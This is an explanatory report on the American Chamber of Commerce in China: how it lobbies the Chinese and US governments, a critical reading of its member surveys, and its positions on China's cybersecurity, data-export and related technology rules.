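# AmCham China on Chinese technology rules, export controls and AI

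## What AmCham China is and how it reaches the two governments

The American Chamber of Commerce in the People's Republic of China (AmCham China) is a Beijing-based association of American companies that do business in China. It sells services and contacts to its more than 800 corporate members and presents their views to the Chinese and US governments, largely through two annual publications. The Business Climate Survey is a questionnaire that members answer each autumn. *American Business in China*, also called the White Paper, is a book of policy recommendations that members draft themselves. Both are relevant to technology policy because members have to follow China's rules on data, cybersecurity and artificial intelligence as well as US export controls, which ban the sale of certain goods, software or technology abroad or require a government licence to send them. Members have a financial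 interest in both sets of rules, which matters when weighing the chamber's claims.

### Origins, members and leadership

The chamber dates itself to 1919, when a predecessor was founded, but the organisation that now publishes the White Paper dates from 1981. According to AmCham China's *Advocacy. Business. Community. The Home of American Business in China* (2026), a special issue of its magazine, the original chamber had eight founding members, and its first president came from Andersen, Meyer & Co., a firm that brought American industrial products to China. It disbanded in 1937, when the war with Japan drove American business out of Beijing. American companies returned after China's economic reforms began, and on 11 November 1981 the chamber rejoined the US Chamber of Commerce, the American national business federation, with 36 members, no staff and no office.

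Membership is open to US companies and non-governmental organisations, to other foreign companies that operate in China or want to, and to individual US citizens. A large company pays RMB 29,900 a year. For RMB 190,000 it can join the Chairman's Circle, which gives it closed-door briefings, priority in the chamber's advocacy and priority invitations to the chamber's Washington trip.

Members elect the board of governors. Each corporate and individual voting representative receives a ballot by email, according to AmCham China's *Meet the 2026 Board of Governors Candidates*, and the chamber announces the results at its annual meeting in December. The full board then picks the chair and vice chairs. Governors have served staggered two-year terms since the 2019 board. Turnout in the election for that board was 44.4%, up from 25.1% in 2016, and AmCham China called it a record. Of the 14 governors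 whom AmCham China announced for 2026, four came from Apple, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia, which makes the AI chips at the centre of US export controls. Boeing, ExxonMobil and FedEx also had seats.

The chairman for 2026 is James Zimmerman, a partner in the Beijing office of the law firm Loeb & Loeb. He took over a board seat with one year left in its term, and this is his fifth term as chairman, after 2007, 2008, 2015 and 2016 (AmCham China, *Finding Common Ground*, 2026). The chairman is responsible for policy and general direction. Michael Hart, the president, runs the staff of more than 50 people. He still held the post on 19 November 2026, when the Chinese state portal China.org.cn covered his appearance at the APEC CEO Summit in Shenzhen (闫, *AmCham China president*, 2026).

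Outside Beijing, the chamber has chapters for Tianjin, Wuhan, Chengdu and the north-eastern cities of Dalian and Shenyang. Its 40-odd committees, which it sometimes calls working groups, do most of the policy work. Volunteers from member companies co-chair them. Some committees cover an industry, and others cover a shared problem. GE Aerospace and Westinghouse, for instance, lead a group on export compliance.

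### Neighbouring bodies

AmCham China describes itself as the only officially recognised American chamber of commerce in China, but a headline about "AmCham" may refer to AmCham Shanghai or AmCham South China, which are separate organisations. AmCham Shanghai has its own president, Eric Zheng, and runs its own survey. The 2026 survey covered 262 of its members, according to *Sharp rebound in business confidence among US companies in China* by Tu, Ma and Chen (2026) in the state-run Global Times. AmCham South China is led by Harley Seyedin, who expressed confidence in the market in Xinhua's *AmCham South China president voices confidence in future of business in China* (2026).

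The US-China Business Council (USCBC) is an association of American companies with its own access to ministers. China's commerce minister, Wang Wentao, received a delegation of its members in March 2026, according to Xinhua's *China welcomes US firms to continue growing in its market* (2026). Two months later, USCBC (2026) announced a meeting in New York with China's foreign minister, Wang Yi. The US Information Technology Office (USITO) is a narrower group that represents technology companies. The European Union Chamber of Commerce in China does for European firms roughly what AmCham China does for American ones.

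These bodies overlap a good deal. Sean Stein chaired AmCham Shanghai from 2022 to 2024 and then became chairman of AmCham China, according to Covington's *Sean Stein Elected Chairman of the AmCham China Board of Governors* (2024). He is now president of the USCBC. USITO and the video-call company Zoom each supply one co-chair of AmCham China's committee on information and communications technology. In May 2026 AmCham China and the USCBC hosted a dinner in Beijing for Senator Steve Daines and a congressional delegation, USCBC (2026) announced. Hart has also joined AmCham Shanghai's separate delegation to Washington, AmCham China reported. These ties help the organisations coordinate, but they make it weaker evidence when two of them raise the same complaint, because both may be relaying concerns from the same companies.

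### From a complaint to a ministry

A company that cannot tell what China's data laws require of it takes the problem to an AmCham China committee, where members compare their experience and look for a shared position. Volunteers, including executives, lawyers and government-affairs staff, then write the White Paper chapter, which is unsigned. The chamber's policy team edits the drafts so that they express common ground rather than any single company's position.

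AmCham China's *2023 American Business in China White Paper* (2023) made the general complaint that conflicting measures, a lack of grace periods and unclear implementation had made compliance with three data and cybersecurity laws costly and cumbersome. The tone had changed somewhat by 2026, when Chen (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post that the new edition credited Beijing with "incremental" advances in clarifying the rules on cross-border data, meaning data that companies collect in China and send abroad or let people abroad access.

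Anonymity lets a company criticise a regulator whose approval it needs, but it also means outsiders cannot tell whether a recommendation comes from one firm or fifty, or how much editing weakened the complaint.

A year after making its recommendations, the chamber grades progress on them in a Recommendation Scorecard, which it prints near the front of the next edition. In 2025 it saw encouraging progress on cosmetics regulation and parts of banking and capital markets, and in 2026 on cosmetics again and on food and drink. The scorecard is useful for following one issue over several years, but the chamber is grading progress on its own recommendations, and a good grade does not show that its lobbying caused the change. The book has grown from just over 100 pages in its earliest editions to more than 600. AmCham China attributes this partly to the spread of foreign business across the Chinese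 economy and partly to old problems that remain unresolved.

The 28th edition came out on 23 April 2026. AmCham China (2026) counted 37 chapters and more than 100 recommendations to the two governments, with contributions from over 200 representatives of member companies. For the previous edition AmCham China (2025) had given the number of drafters as over 100. The new edition also set out five policy priorities for the year:

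- limit tariffs and export controls to genuine national security concerns, and make policy more predictable
- apply regulations clearly and consistently at every level of government
- give foreign companies fair market access and equal treatment
- expand exchanges between people and rebuild channels between officials
- support consumer demand in China, with foreign businesses able to take part

The first of these speaks to Washington as much as to Beijing, while the second, third and fifth mostly concern China.

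Chinese officials see the text early. Speakers at the launch conference included researchers from institutes under the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, and the State Council, China's cabinet. GE Aerospace, Amway, ExxonMobil and Meta sponsored the event, according to AmCham China (2026). AmCham China then formally delivers the text over the summer and autumn. AmCham China (2026) reported that on 17 June 2026 Zimmerman and Hart led a member delegation that gave the new edition to senior Chinese officials and discussed its recommendations and the conditions for foreign-invested companies.

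AmCham China held 30 meetings in 2025 to deliver its white paper to Chinese officials, including those in provincial and city governments. In July, according to the chamber's *Latest White Paper Delivery Meetings* (2025), Hart's delegation presented the paper to a vice minister at the customs administration and, three days later, to Vice Minister of Commerce Li Chenggang, with whom it raised China's export controls on rare earths, among other subjects. In October the delegation met a vice president of the State Council's Development Research Center (AmCham China, 2025).

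So a complaint raised in a committee can reach a vice minister within months. The official response is harder to establish. According to AmCham China, when a delegation met Vice Minister of Commerce Wang Shouwen in July 2024, he spoke at length about contacts between the two countries' commerce ministries and China's long-term economic outlook, and encouraged American companies to invest more.

Limited access to the 2026 edition also makes this communication hard for outsiders to follow. AmCham China (2026) sent the download link to its card-holding members and gave everyone else a summary. The full 2018 and 2023 editions are public, so anyone can check the wording of their recommendations. For 2026, the public has to rely mainly on the chamber's summaries and press accounts.

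### The Washington route

The chamber's main channel to the US government is the Doorknock, a delegation of up to 20 China-based executives that spends a week in Washington each May. Delegates must be members, and the chairman approves each one. Candidates are usually board members, committee co-chairs or representatives of companies in the more expensive membership tiers.

AmCham China's 2026 trip involves advocacy in the ordinary sense of the word, although the chamber's guide for members describes the focus as "not formal advocacy, but informed dialogue". The call for delegates asked participants to spend about two hours a week beforehand on preparation calls and "message development", and to communicate the chamber's priorities consistently.

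The 2026 delegation was in Washington from 11 to 15 May, the week President Trump met President Xi in Beijing. It held ten meetings on Capitol Hill and then visited The Asia Group, a consultancy, to discuss the summit and the week's meetings, according to AmCham China's *DC Doorknock 2026* (2026). That day ended with a reception for USITO's new managing director. Delegates also had tickets to the China Business Conference, which AmCham China runs with the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. Hart spoke there on a panel with the president of AmCham Shanghai and a vice president of the European Union Chamber. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) kept the sessions off the record unless it specified otherwise.

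Much of the week was private, but AmCham China (2025) published a day-by-day account of the 2025 visit. That delegation met officials at the Office of the US Trade Representative, the departments of State, Commerce and the Treasury, and the National Security Council. It also dined at the Chinese ambassador's residence. On Capitol Hill it visited nine congressional offices; the account lists four meetings with a named senator or representative and five with a senator's office. Staff of the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party also briefed the delegates. The delegates described conditions for American firms in China and asked for more congressional visits there and more exchanges between the two peoples. Senator Daines, one of those they met, led the delegation that dined in Beijing a year later, but the sequence alone does not show whether the request played any part in his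 trip.

Zimmerman and Hart also took a smaller group to Washington on 24–26 February 2026, when the administration was preparing for the summit. AmCham China listed meetings at the Treasury and the Commerce Department, among others. But most of the chamber's contact is with the Chinese government. By its own count, it held more than 100 meetings with Chinese government representatives in 2025, 35 of them at ministerial level or above, and more than 20 with the US government.

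### A chamber between two governments

That imbalance follows from what members need. Most of them sell in China, where they depend on licences, approvals and procurement decisions, and an association that lost its access to ministries would be of little use to them. The chamber's annual dinner in January 2026 had the US ambassador and a vice chairman of China's top political advisory body as keynote speakers. But the chamber also needs to be heard in Washington, where closeness to Chinese officials can count against it. Zimmerman says that American politicians once saw China mainly as a partner, and that "every action is now viewed through the lens of national security". He also criticises Beijing for antagonising its neighbours and failing to give foreign companies a level playing field.

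One member of the audience he describes, House select committee chairman John Moolenaar, spoke at the US Chamber of Commerce during the week of the 2026 Doorknock about the "dangerous operating environment" for American businesses in China, according to the Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026). Chinese officials draw the opposite lesson from AmCham China's work. Days after the White Paper appeared, a spokesperson for the China Council for the Promotion of International Trade, a trade-promotion body whose chairman had spoken at the January dinner, cited its figures on profits and investment plans. The council concluded that the two economies remain deeply intertwined, CGTN (2026) reported. Caixin Global's *US Firms in China Face Rising Compliance Burdens, AmCham China Says* (2026) led instead with the White Paper's account of the costs that trade measures, data privacy rules and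 export controls impose on companies. The text supports both readings, so readers can learn little about its overall balance from either side's citations.

Writing for two audiences also affects the chamber's wording. The 2023 edition prints English and Chinese on facing pages. The English text says China refused to speak out against Russia's "invasion" of Ukraine, while the Chinese text says it had not yet publicly opposed the "special military operation", Moscow's term, which the chamber put in quotation marks. Pandemic controls made it "impossible" for members to plan a business strategy, according to the English, but only difficult according to the Chinese. The chamber printed both criticisms in both languages, in a book meant for Chinese ministries, but they are milder in the Chinese text, which Chinese officials are more likely to read.

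## What the Business Climate Survey measures and finds

Unlike the unsigned White Paper chapters, the Business Climate Survey gives at least a rough count of the companies behind a complaint. AmCham China has run it every year since 1999 and gives the results to the US and Chinese governments. The percentages are a fair record of what the responding companies told the chamber. Changes from one year to the next are harder to interpret, because the companies, the answer choices and the political circumstances change too.

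### Who answers

AmCham China surveyed its members for the *2026 China Business Climate Survey Report* (2026) between 22 October and 20 November 2025 and received 368 valid responses. It sorted them into four main sectors: technology and other research-intensive industries (86 companies), resources and industry (71), consumer goods and services (99) and other services (87). Another 25 fitted none of these. The technology group includes aerospace companies, drug makers and medical-device makers as well as hardware and telecoms firms. The chamber does not break this group down further, so a "tech" percentage may partly reflect hospital purchasing or aircraft parts.

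Just over half of respondents were senior country managers, and about four in ten companies had fewer than 250 employees in China.

Members choose whether to take part, so the respondents are not a random sample. The chamber did not print a response rate for 2026. It has more than 800 corporate members, so if each response came from a different member, fewer than half took part. AmCham China's *2016 China Business Climate Survey Report* (2016) gave a response rate of 55%, with 532 of 961 members answering at least some questions. Its analysis used the 496 responses that were reasonably complete.

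Self-selection could bias the results in either direction. Companies that have left China have probably left the chamber too, which would lead the survey to understate departures. But members with a grievance may be more willing to fill in a long questionnaire. The published results don't show which effect is larger.

The mix of companies also shifts between editions. AmCham China's *2025 China Business Climate Survey Report* (2025) also had 368 responses, but not necessarily from the same companies. Between the two editions, the technology group shrank from 91 to 86 and the consumer group grew from 92 to 99. Even with random samples of this size, chance could move an overall result by about seven percentage points from one year to the next, and a technology result by about 15. These margins do not strictly apply to a survey of volunteers, but they are a reason not to read much into a change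 of two or three points. The chamber also redrew its sector groups for the 2016 edition, so earlier sector results are not directly comparable with later ones.

### When a new answer comes first

The survey asks each company to pick its five biggest business challenges from a list. AmCham China added "Slowing Chinese economy" to the list for the 2026 edition, and it was the most common choice, picked by 64% of companies. Rising US-China tensions, which had ranked first in the previous five editions, came second with 58%.

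The 64% cannot be compared with an earlier figure because the option was new. Companies may have worried just as much the year before. In previous years, members could not have used this question to express the unease about growth that Chen described as "a sentiment unseen in previous years". Each company could still choose only five options, so the new one may also have drawn choices away from others. However, optimism rose on a question that the chamber asked in both years, with 48% of companies optimistic about domestic growth over the next two years, 11 points more than in the previous edition.

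AmCham China instead attributed the change in the top-ranked challenge to improved US-China relations. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, while the survey was open. The share of companies expecting relations to deteriorate over the coming year fell from 51% to 21%, far too large a drop to be due to chance. The meeting is a plausible cause, but the chamber did not separate answers given before it from those given afterwards. The share naming tensions as a top challenge fell from 63% to 58%, a change small enough that the meeting, the new option or a slightly different set of companies could explain it.

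Something similar happened a year earlier with competition. In the 2024 edition, 24% of companies chose competition from privately owned Chinese companies. In 2025 the option also covered state-owned companies, and 39% chose it. The two figures are therefore not directly comparable, though Chinese competitors may well have become stronger.

### What members report about technology

The table combines the rankings in the 2025 and 2026 reports. It gives the percentage of all responding companies that named each challenge among their top five. A dash means the challenge fell outside the overall top five and the chamber printed no figure for it in that ranking.

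| Challenge | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China tensions | 78 | 56 | 66 | 61 | 63 | 58 |
| Inconsistent or unclear rules and enforcement | 37 | 31 | 32 | 30 | 25 | 26 |
| Regulatory compliance risks | – | 28 | 25 | – | 26 | – |
| Data security | 26 | 23 | – | 26 | 21 | – |
| Figure for the fifth-placed challenge | 26 | 23 | 25 | 24 | 24 | 26 |

In every edition shown, more than half of the companies were worried about tensions between the two governments. These tensions were still the most common concern among technology companies in 2026, cited by 63%, while 50% cited the slowing economy.

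Data security was among the top five challenges in 2022 and again in 2024, when it ranked fourth with 26%. In 2025 it fell to 21% and dropped out of the top five. It was also outside the top five in 2026, but this does not show that concern kept falling, because the fifth-ranked challenge that year had 26%, the same share data security had in 2024.

Answers to another question give better evidence that companies are less worried than they were. In the 2016 report, 52% of companies thought the risk of leaked intellectual property and data security threats was greater in China than elsewhere, down from 60% a year earlier. In the 2026 edition, 27% thought so. The companies answering have changed over that decade, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large fall.

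In the 2026 edition, 29% of companies named possible decoupling, a deliberate reduction of technology ties between the US and China, as a barrier to innovation in China. Another 21% named increasingly restrictive cybersecurity policies, 19% weak protection of intellectual property, 16% data privacy rules and 10% government-directed replacement of imports with Chinese products. None of these shares changed by more than three percentage points from the previous year. The decoupling answer does not show which government companies blame, since US export controls and Chinese self-reliance policies can both cut technology ties.

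AmCham China's summary gives 88% as the share of technology companies concerned about unfair treatment in market access, but the figure appears to come from a different question, about how far a lack of market access hampered their operations. In response to that question, 88% of technology companies reported some effect or a significant one. A company can lack access to a market because the rules shut out everyone except a state monopoly, or because they favour Chinese competitors, and only the second is unfair treatment of foreigners. When the survey asked directly how government policy and enforcement treated foreign companies in their industry, 37% of technology companies answered "unfairly", down from 49% a year earlier. The two groups had only 86 and 91 companies, so the drop could be due to chance.

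The survey also asked what companies most wanted from trade talks and let them choose up to three answers. Further tariff cuts came first with 59%, up from 27% in the previous edition. Of the other answers, 19% of companies chose narrower export controls and 17% chose changes to China's data policies, down from 27%. Some of the fall in the share choosing data policies may reflect the tariff fight of 2025, because a company that chose tariffs had one fewer choice for everything else.

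### Export controls and the missing base

AmCham China concluded that tariffs were hurting members less than in spring 2025, while export controls were becoming "increasingly prominent". The evidence for one of these conclusions is much stronger than for the other.

The tariff answers can be compared with those from a "flash survey" that the chamber ran in May 2025, soon after the two governments had raised tariffs on each other to triple digits. In May, 65% of companies said Chinese tariffs on American goods affected them; by the autumn, 46% did. Among companies hit by US tariffs, the share reporting that the tariffs had made their operations unprofitable fell from 33% to 12%. The chamber did not publish the number of companies that answered the flash survey, so it is hard to know how closely the two groups of respondents match, but both shares fell.

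The charts on export controls include no earlier figures, so they cannot show whether the effects grew. The only related question with a comparison is about what companies want from trade talks, where the share choosing narrower controls fell from 21% to 19%.

There is also a problem of size. Among companies affected by export controls, 65% reported higher compliance and operating costs, and 38% were changing their supply chains or planning to. The report does not give the number of companies behind these percentages. An earlier chart asks which non-tariff barriers had increased for companies because of bilateral tensions, and about 14% chose "subject to export control regulations". If only those companies went on to answer the detailed questions, the calculation is:

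- 14% of 368 is about 52 companies
- 65% of 52 is about 34 companies with higher costs
- 38% of 52 is about 20 companies changing their supply chains

This is an inference. The printed percentages on the effects of the controls could all come from 52 answers, which supports it, but they could also come from 48. With either number, one company changing its answer would move a percentage by about two points.

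The questions also combine the two governments' controls. Companies named restricted products including advanced semiconductors, which Washington controls, and rare earths, which Beijing controls. The 65% therefore includes both companies waiting for a Chinese licence to buy magnets and companies that need an American licence to sell chips. The figure is reasonable evidence that controls cost affected members money, but it cannot show how much of that cost comes from US policy.

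### A second survey of American companies

The US-China Business Council (USCBC) asks about US and Chinese controls separately and prints the number of answers under each chart. *Member Survey 2026* (Sullivan, 2026) reports on 175 responses from February and March 2026. Of the 159 companies that answered the question about US export controls and sanctions, 46% said these had affected them. In the *2025 Member Survey* (US-China Business Council, 2025), around 40% had reported negative effects. In 2026, 36% said Chinese controls and sanctions had affected them.

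Sullivan mistakenly writes that half of respondents have lost market share in China because of US export controls. The chart beside that sentence covers only the 72 companies that answered about the effects of controls. Half of those is 36 companies, somewhat less than a quarter of those that answered whether controls affected them. The 61% that lost sales to Chinese competitors are about 44 of the same 72 companies.

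The council's 46% and AmCham China's 14% can both be correct because they answer different questions. The council asked whether US controls had any impact, while the chamber asked whether particular barriers had increased over the past year. The surveys also had different respondents. The council's worked in both the United States and China, and half had annual revenue in China of at least $1 billion.

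The widest gap between the surveys is on export controls. Asked about priorities for negotiations, 54% of the council's respondents chose US or Chinese export controls, while 19% in AmCham China's survey wanted controls narrowed. Differences in who answered may help explain the gap. The council found that headquarters tend to focus on geopolitical risks and teams in China on day-to-day operations, and AmCham China's survey mostly reaches the teams in China. The lists of answers also differed, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gap comes from who answered and how much from the wording.

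The council's results are more helpful on the two trends AmCham China's survey leaves uncertain. "China's macroeconomy" rose from fifth place on the council's list of challenges in 2025 to second in 2026, behind US-China relations. This suggests that worry about the economy increased, which the chamber's 64% cannot show. Data policy fell out of the council's top ten challenges for the first time since 2017, which fits the lower priority the chamber's members gave it. The overlap between the two organisations limits how much this agreement proves.

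### Internet blocking and VPNs

In the 2010s the chamber also asked members about China's blocking of foreign websites. According to *US firms worried over Internet security, survey says* (2014), 56% of companies in that year's survey said internet censorship impeded their business. In 2016, AmCham China reported that nearly 80% felt a negative or somewhat negative effect. More than half said the controls blocked them from using online tools or reaching information (Daily Sabah, 2016).

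More than 20% of companies in the 2016 survey said censorship had a positive or somewhat positive effect on them, a result that received less attention than the 80% reporting a negative effect. Most of these companies had fewer than 1,000 employees, and the chamber suggested that blocking could shield some companies, including in hospitality and travel, from competitors. The two groups add up to nearly all respondents, so the question probably had no neutral answer, or the chamber left neutral answers out. Either would make the 80% higher than if neutral answers had been counted, and would make the rise from 56% a poor measure of how much conditions had worsened.

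The claim became stronger as people repeated it. In *Censorship in China Also Blocks Business Growth* (2016), a Wall Street Journal article, Zimmerman wrote that almost 80% of the companies polled agreed that the restrictions "significantly interfere" with their ability to operate. That figure included companies that had answered only "somewhat negatively".

That spring the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) had added the blocking system to its annual list of foreign trade barriers. USTR said eight of the world's 25 busiest websites were blocked. It called the filtering "a significant burden to foreign suppliers", in a passage quoted by Davidson, then a research associate at the Council on Foreign Relations. China's internet regulator denied that censorship was a trade barrier, Reuters reported in *China Internet Regulator Says Web Censorship Not a Trade Barrier* (2016).

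It is not clear whether American officials relied on the survey. They could easily have seen the results, which came out in January, before the listing, and which the chamber presents to the US government. But Reuters, Daily Sabah, Zimmerman and the chamber itself, not the officials, put the survey figure next to the official finding. The passages they quoted from USTR concern blocked websites and foreign suppliers and do not mention the survey.

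USTR returned to the subject in 2018, when China was restricting virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt internet traffic and can get around the blocks. TorrentFreak's *China's Website and VPN Blocking Hurts Business, US Says* (2018) reported that USTR said the restrictions had a "particularly dire effect" on foreign businesses, which depend on VPNs for confidential communication. The quoted passage again contains no survey figure.

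The 2026 edition of the Business Climate Survey no longer measures how much blocking or VPN restrictions harm members' business. It mentions censorship only as a possible reason why companies struggle to recruit foreign staff.

### Different headlines from the same answers

Zimmerman chose the word "resilience" for the 2026 edition, and the report's headings tend to support him because they combine neutral and positive answers. About 79% of companies had a "positive or neutral" outlook on US-China relations, but only 27% expected them to improve. Another heading gives 70% as the share of companies that felt more welcome in China or saw no change, but 29% felt more welcome, five points lower than the year before. One heading goes further in the Chinese text, giving 74% as the share of companies that reported equal treatment with domestic firms, while the English heading gives 74% for "equal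 or better treatment".

Outside users choose which findings to emphasise. The Chinese trade-promotion council that cited the chamber's work in the spring focused on profits and investment plans. The 2026 survey has figures that suit this emphasis, with 52% of companies expecting to make a profit in 2025 and 57% planning to invest more in China. In the South China Morning Post, Chen emphasised unease about growth and Beijing's focus on security. The survey supports that too, as a third of companies earned lower profit margins in China than globally, and 43% planned to cut investment or not increase it.

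AmCham China and the USCBC published accurate but very different headlines about companies leaving China. AmCham China led with the 71% of companies that were not considering moving production or sourcing out of the country. Another 18% had started to move and 8% were considering it, for a total of 26%. The USCBC asked a similar question and led with its finding that a record 29% had moved or planned to move some operations. In AmCham China's survey, the share staying and the share already moving both rose from the previous year because fewer companies were undecided.

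## Positions on China's cybersecurity, data and AI rules

Members' concern about data security fell between the 2024 and 2025 surveys. In the meantime, in March 2024, China stopped requiring many companies to seek approval or file a contract before sending ordinary personal data abroad. AmCham China had asked for some of this relief. It has had much less success with its other requests, including a lighter Cybersecurity Law and a clear definition of "important data".

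### The Cybersecurity Law

The Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 June 2017. It restricts operators of critical information infrastructure (essential systems in fields such as energy, transport and finance) from sending personal information and important data abroad. Chinese rules define important data as data whose leak or misuse could harm national security, the economy or the public interest. The law also requires a security review when these operators buy network products that could affect national security.

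AmCham China lobbied on the law mainly alongside other business groups. Between February and August 2017, its information and communications technology forum listed six submissions on draft rules, covering security reviews, data exports, encryption, critical infrastructure and e-commerce. In May it also listed a letter from a global group of associations about how China would implement the law. The letter went to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet and data, and to the Communist Party's leading group on cyberspace. AmCham China reported that it met the CAC on 11 July to deliver a White Paper chapter for the first time.

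One of the 2017 drafts would have introduced security assessments for data exports. The CAC's assessment rules took effect only in September 2022, and it is not clear whether business objections contributed to the delay.

The fullest public statement of the chamber's objections is the ICT chapter of the 2023 White Paper. There AmCham China argued that the Cybersecurity Law left wide room for discrimination against foreign suppliers. It also objected to several systems that enforce the law or work alongside it:

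| System | What it involves | What the chamber wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity review | Officials review critical infrastructure purchases, platforms' data processing and overseas listings by companies with data on more than 1 million users | Reviews based on technical standards instead of a product's origin, and no 1 million threshold |
| Multi-level protection scheme | Companies grade their IT systems from one to five; systems at level three and above connect to the police system | A narrower scope, with supporting standards treated as voluntary |
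| Police inspections | Police can test a company's network on site or remotely | No intrusive scanning, and a chance for companies to demonstrate compliance themselves |
| Vulnerability reporting | Companies report a security flaw to the industry ministry within two days of finding it | International practice, under which the finder notifies only the supplier |

The chamber's objection to vulnerability reporting is persuasive whatever the companies' commercial interests. It pointed out that most flaws take longer than two days to fix, so the ministry would hold details of flaws that attackers could still exploit. The chamber had less evidence for its warning that officials could use security reviews to retaliate against foreign companies. One review criterion is the risk that politics or diplomacy will interrupt supply, which a supplier cannot control, but the chapter contains no example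 of a review used to retaliate.

The law has since become stricter. China's legislature amended it on 28 October 2025, effective 1 January 2026. Three lawyers from JunHe, a member firm, explained the changes in AmCham China's (2026) magazine. The maximum fine for companies is now RMB 10 million, and critical infrastructure operators face tighter oversight of what they buy. Foreign organisations can now be liable for any activity that endangers China's cybersecurity. Previously, the law covered only overseas conduct that harmed critical infrastructure, according to the legal guide Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). But the amendments also bring the law closer to China's two newer data laws, which partly addresses the chamber's complaint that the three overlapped.

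### The Data Security and Personal Information Protection Laws

The Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, sorts data by importance and imposes heavier duties on companies that handle important data. The Personal Information Protection Law, which took effect in November 2021, makes consent the main legal basis for using personal data and can require separate consent for sending it abroad. It also covers foreign companies that offer products to people in China or analyse their behaviour.

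AmCham China's main legal objection was that Chinese law has no "legitimate interest" basis, which in the European Union can allow a company to process personal data without consent. The chamber also wanted China to exclude business contact details from the definition of personal information, as Singapore does. It asked for a careful definition of "important data" that left out commercial data.

The chamber objected to data localisation, the requirement to keep data in China, on security as well as cost grounds. Some members had found that Chinese data centres lacked experience in defending their servers against attack. Banks faced an even stricter rule, a 2019 order that generally barred them from transferring customer data abroad if they had collected it for anti-money-laundering checks. The chamber said this prevented international banks from using their global systems. The JunHe lawyers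 wrote that, to simplify compliance reviews, China's central bank and other regulators published guidance in 2025 on 108 common situations in which financial companies send data abroad.

The White Paper's general complaint about conflicting measures, unclear implementation and missing grace periods is only partly convincing. The definition of important data was unsettled, but the main data-transfer rules included grace periods. Companies had six months to comply with the 2022 security assessment, as the White Paper's own ICT chapter notes, and the CAC also allowed six months for existing transfers to meet its 2023 rules on standard contracts. Companies could still reasonably say that six months was too short when they did not know which data the rules covered.

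On this subject the Chinese text is sometimes harsher than the English. The English says the security assessment imposes heavy costs "without significant benefits" to core national security interests, while the Chinese says it brings them no benefit. The English text also misstates the CAC's 2022 fine on the ride-hailing company Didi as RMB 8,026 billion. The Chinese gives the correct figure, RMB 8.026 billion.

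### Sending data abroad before and after 2024

Letting staff abroad open data on a server in China counts as exporting it, according to *《数据出境安全评估办法》答记者问*, official answers that the Cyberspace Administration of China published with the 2022 rules.

Those rules required a government security assessment for any export of important data and any export of personal information by a critical infrastructure operator. Companies that held personal information on more than 1 million people also needed an assessment to send any of it abroad. Other companies needed one once they had exported data on more than 100,000 people, or sensitive data on more than 10,000, since 1 January of the previous year. Sensitive data includes health records, financial accounts and biometrics.

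Creemers (2022), in *Outbound Data Transfer Security Assessment Measures*, translated the procedure:

1. The company assesses the risks itself and drafts a contract with the foreign recipient.
2. It applies through the provincial cyberspace office, which has five working days to check that the application is complete.
3. The CAC has seven working days to decide whether to accept the application.
4. The CAC then has 45 working days to finish the assessment, and can extend that period in complicated cases.

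The official stages could take up to 57 working days without an extension. Approval lasted two years. A company could ask the CAC to reconsider a refusal, but the second decision was final. AmCham China objected to having to disclose details such as data centre locations and IP addresses. It also argued that the number of people whose data was involved was a poor measure of risk, particularly when a multinational was only sending employee records to headquarters to administer benefits.

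From June 2023 companies below the assessment thresholds could use a standard contract instead. They had to assess the effect on the people concerned, sign the CAC's template with the foreign recipient and file it with the provincial office within ten working days of it taking effect. They could not split a large transfer into smaller ones to stay below the thresholds, according to PCPD's *Cyberspace Administration of China promulgated Measures on the Standard Contract* (2023), a notice from Hong Kong's privacy regulator. The other option was certification by a specialised body, but the CAC's detailed rules for it took effect only in January 2026, according to Chambers' *Investing In... 2026* (2026).

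On 22 March 2024 the CAC relaxed all three requirements (*Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows*, translated by Hao, 2024). A company that is not a critical infrastructure operator can now export ordinary personal data on fewer than 100,000 people a year without an assessment, contract or certification. It needs a contract or certification for 100,000 to 1 million people, and an assessment for more than that. For sensitive data, the assessment threshold is still 10,000 people, and smaller exports need a contract or certification. The count now starts on 1 January of the current year. Simply holding data on more than 1 million people no longer triggers an assessment.

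Suppose a retailer sends its overseas headquarters the names and email addresses of 60,000 new customers a year, spread evenly over the year. The retailer does not run critical infrastructure, holds data on fewer than 1 million people and exports no sensitive or important data.

Under the old rules, the retailer's count would have reached 60,000 people by the end of its first year and 100,000 by the end of August in its second, when it would have needed a security assessment to continue exporting data. In the third year, the first year's customers would have dropped out of the count, but the second year's 60,000 would have remained, so the count would have reached 100,000 again in August. Under the new rules, the count starts at zero each January and never exceeds 60,000, so the retailer is exempt.

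Small changes to the example give different results. The middle column describes the rules between June 2023 and March 2024:

| What the retailer exports each year | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Data on 60,000 new customers | Assessment once the count passes 100,000 | Exempt |
| Data on the same 60,000 customers every year | Contract or certification | Exempt |
| Data on 60,000 new customers, including health data on 6,000 | Assessment | Contract or certification for the health data |
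| Data on 60,000 customers, while holding data on 2 million people in China | Assessment | Exempt |
| Data on 600,000 new customers | Assessment | Contract or certification |

The second row depends on counting each person once. The CAC said companies should count this way when it issued the 2024 rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China presented a gift to foreign executives by loosening data export rules* (2024), a newsletter article. The rules also exempt employee data that a company needs to manage staff across borders, and data needed to fulfil a customer's contract, such as a hotel booking.

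An exempt company must still tell people about the transfer, assess its effects and protect the data, and it needs separate consent if consent is its legal basis. It must also keep the assessment on file for three years, according to the law firm Hunton. Companies that are not exempt can face penalties for skipping the formal procedures. After a data breach in May 2025, police found that Dior's Shanghai company had sent customer data to France without completing the required transfer procedure, the JunHe lawyers wrote. It had also failed to inform customers properly or encrypt the data. The resulting penalty was China's first publicly reported one for illegally exporting personal information.

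### Lobbying, the economy and the 2024 exemptions

The employee exemption closely matches what AmCham China requested in 2023. The chamber also got part of what it wanted on important data. Since 2024, a company has needed an assessment for important data only if an authority has notified it that its data is important or has publicly classified it as such. But China did not create a legitimate-interest basis or abandon localisation, and it still uses the number of people whose data is transferred to decide which transfers need scrutiny.

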